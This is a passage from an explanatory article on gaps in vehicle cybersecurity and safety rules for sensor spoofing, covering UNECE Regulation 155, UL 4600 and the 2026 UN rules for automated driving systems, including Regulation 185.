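- "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" appears under external connectivity. The listed protection is security controls for systems with remote access, which would not stop a laser.
- Manipulation of the information a sensor collects appears under physical tampering. The example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and the listed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. An attacker 100 m away needs no access to the car.

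Elsewhere, the annex suggests countering manipulated sensor data by comparing data from different sources, but the suggestion appears in an entry about falsified driving records.

Despite these gaps, UNECE requires manufacturers to assess "any other relevant risk" and to find another suitable protection when the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. Whether this includes a roadside laser depends on how the manufacturer and the authority interpret the definition. The regulation mentions ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and an early version of ISO 21448 only as examples of what assessors should know. Amendments under discussion in 2026 concern multi-stage approval and low-risk devices, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

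### Safety cases and the new UN rules

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that covers the whole system, including its machine learning, sensors and operating conditions, and for an independent assessment of that case. The safety case can address sensor spoofing as well as fog. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so the quality of the assessment depends on the assessor's willingness to challenge weak evidence.

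The UN has now adopted a similar approach for automated driving. In June 2026, its vehicle forum approved identical rules in separate votes under two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs lists the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement do. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

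The new rules require an automated driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that the draft had no single performance threshold.

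This flexibility is justified because a fixed mileage requirement would repeat the problem that RAND identified. But two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence. Much will depend on the details of the rules. For example, a June proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. An assessor could then ask whether the simulated lidar had ever been compared with a real one in fog.

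Draft guidance on incident reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers. But a spoofing attack with a laser can hide a pedestrian from the car while every control unit works normally, so a manufacturer might not recognise the incident as reportable.

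The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios, according to EUR-Lex. In the US, companies certify their own vehicles and NHTSA can act on defects afterwards, as in its investigation of Tesla's FSD.

A company's safety team may exclude sensor spoofing because it is a cyber threat, while the security team may exclude it because nobody has broken into the car. A safety case can prevent this by assigning the risk to one team and stating what an attacker can't achieve, with the tests that support that claim. Authorities that apply Regulation 155 can already ask for such a claim, because they must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment is not exhaustive.
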